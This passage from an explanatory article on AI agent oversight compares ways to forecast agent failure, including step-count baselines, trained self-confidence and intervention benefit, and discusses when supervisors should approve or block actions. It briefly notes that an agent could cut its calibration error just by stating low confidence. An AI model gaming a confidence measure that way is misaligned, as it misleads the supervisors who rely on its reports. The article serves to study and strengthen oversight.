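A simple model using only the number of steps taken so far performed about as well as the agent's forecast. Its AUROC was slightly lower (0.56 against 0.59), but its Brier score was better (0.228 against 0.251). The product of the agent's confidences in its individual steps reached an AUROC of 0.63, perhaps partly because a product shrinks as steps accumulate and so also reflects their number. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its forecasts had a Brier score 0.054 worse than the step-number model's. The step-number model had an advantage, however, because it was fitted to marked runs, while the forecasts were used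 as stated.

Training can improve the forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with a squared penalty like the one used on reasoning models, but applied it to the difference between the confidence stated at each step and the outcome of the whole run. The reward also included terms for following the required format and keeping the confidences varied. After training on recorded runs, the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. But predictions from step number and output length alone scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, so the trained confidence predicted the outcome better only on WebShop.

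Hathidara therefore also looked at the first three steps alone, where the step number is almost uninformative. On those steps, training an agent while it acted in ALFWorld raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. Most of this gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. The agent got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. On TextWorld it improved at this, but only early in the run.

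The calibration error on ALFWorld fell from 0.42 to at most 0.12, but the agent could cut its error a great deal just by stating low confidence. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's confidence appears in plain text, but the method requires training the agent, which a black-box user can't do.

### Final success or the next step?

A supervisor can't use a forecast of final success to decide whether to block the next action, because the agent may be about to take a good step in a run that will fail, or a harmful step in a run that will still count as a success. Hathidara trains on the final outcome partly because many different actions can be reasonable at the same point, so there may be no single correct step to compare with. Data for single steps is also scarce. Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label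 every turn.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe a shift towards using uncertainty to steer agents, for instance to decide when to call a tool or look for more information. For that purpose, the risk of failure isn't enough. Lin and colleagues set out a different target, the benefit of stepping in now:

A = expected value if someone intervenes − expected value if the agent continues

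Suppose two runs each have a 40% chance of failing. In the first, the agent hasn't bought a ticket yet, and asking the customer a question would cut the risk to 10%. In the second, it has already bought a nonrefundable ticket, and asking would change nothing. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, A is 0.3 in the first run and 0 in the second, although both have the same risk score.

A supervisor therefore needs a warning while the action can still be stopped. The system can resample the proposed call before any payment, deletion or message, and require the supervisor's approval for the most damaging kinds of action regardless of the uncertainty score. Approval can also catch errors that resampling misses because every sample repeats them.

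### What the outputs leave out

A provider may hide the reasoning behind an agent's action, so the user can't see which alternatives the agent considered or how close it came to choosing them. A black-box user also can't see the model's internal representations or token probabilities. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), methods based on internal representations predicted success better than methods based on token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and environment.

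The agent and the user can also see only part of the state of the outside world. Oh and colleagues distinguish the log of messages, which the agent can read in full, from the database behind its tools, which it sees only through the results they return. If a booking system reports success but records the wrong passenger, every later message may be consistent and confident, though checking the booking record would reveal the error.

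Comparable runs are also hard to collect. With 50 graded runs, the size of τ²-bench's airline set, an observed success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eleven percentage points. Real tasks differ in length and in the tools they need, so a company may have far fewer than 50 runs of one kind. A provider update can also make earlier runs unrepresentative.

Finally, the user may not have said enough. Suppose a customer asks for a flight to Sydney and means the Sydney in Nova Scotia. Every run might book a flight to Australia, and their agreement would suggest no uncertainty at all. Lin and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which question to ask, based on how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants:

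gain = H(intent before asking) − average H(intent after the answer)

where H is entropy. If the agent puts 80% on Australia and 20% on Canada, H is 0.50 nats. Asking which country removes all of it, while asking about a window seat removes none. The agent should ask only if the best question gains more than the interruption costs.
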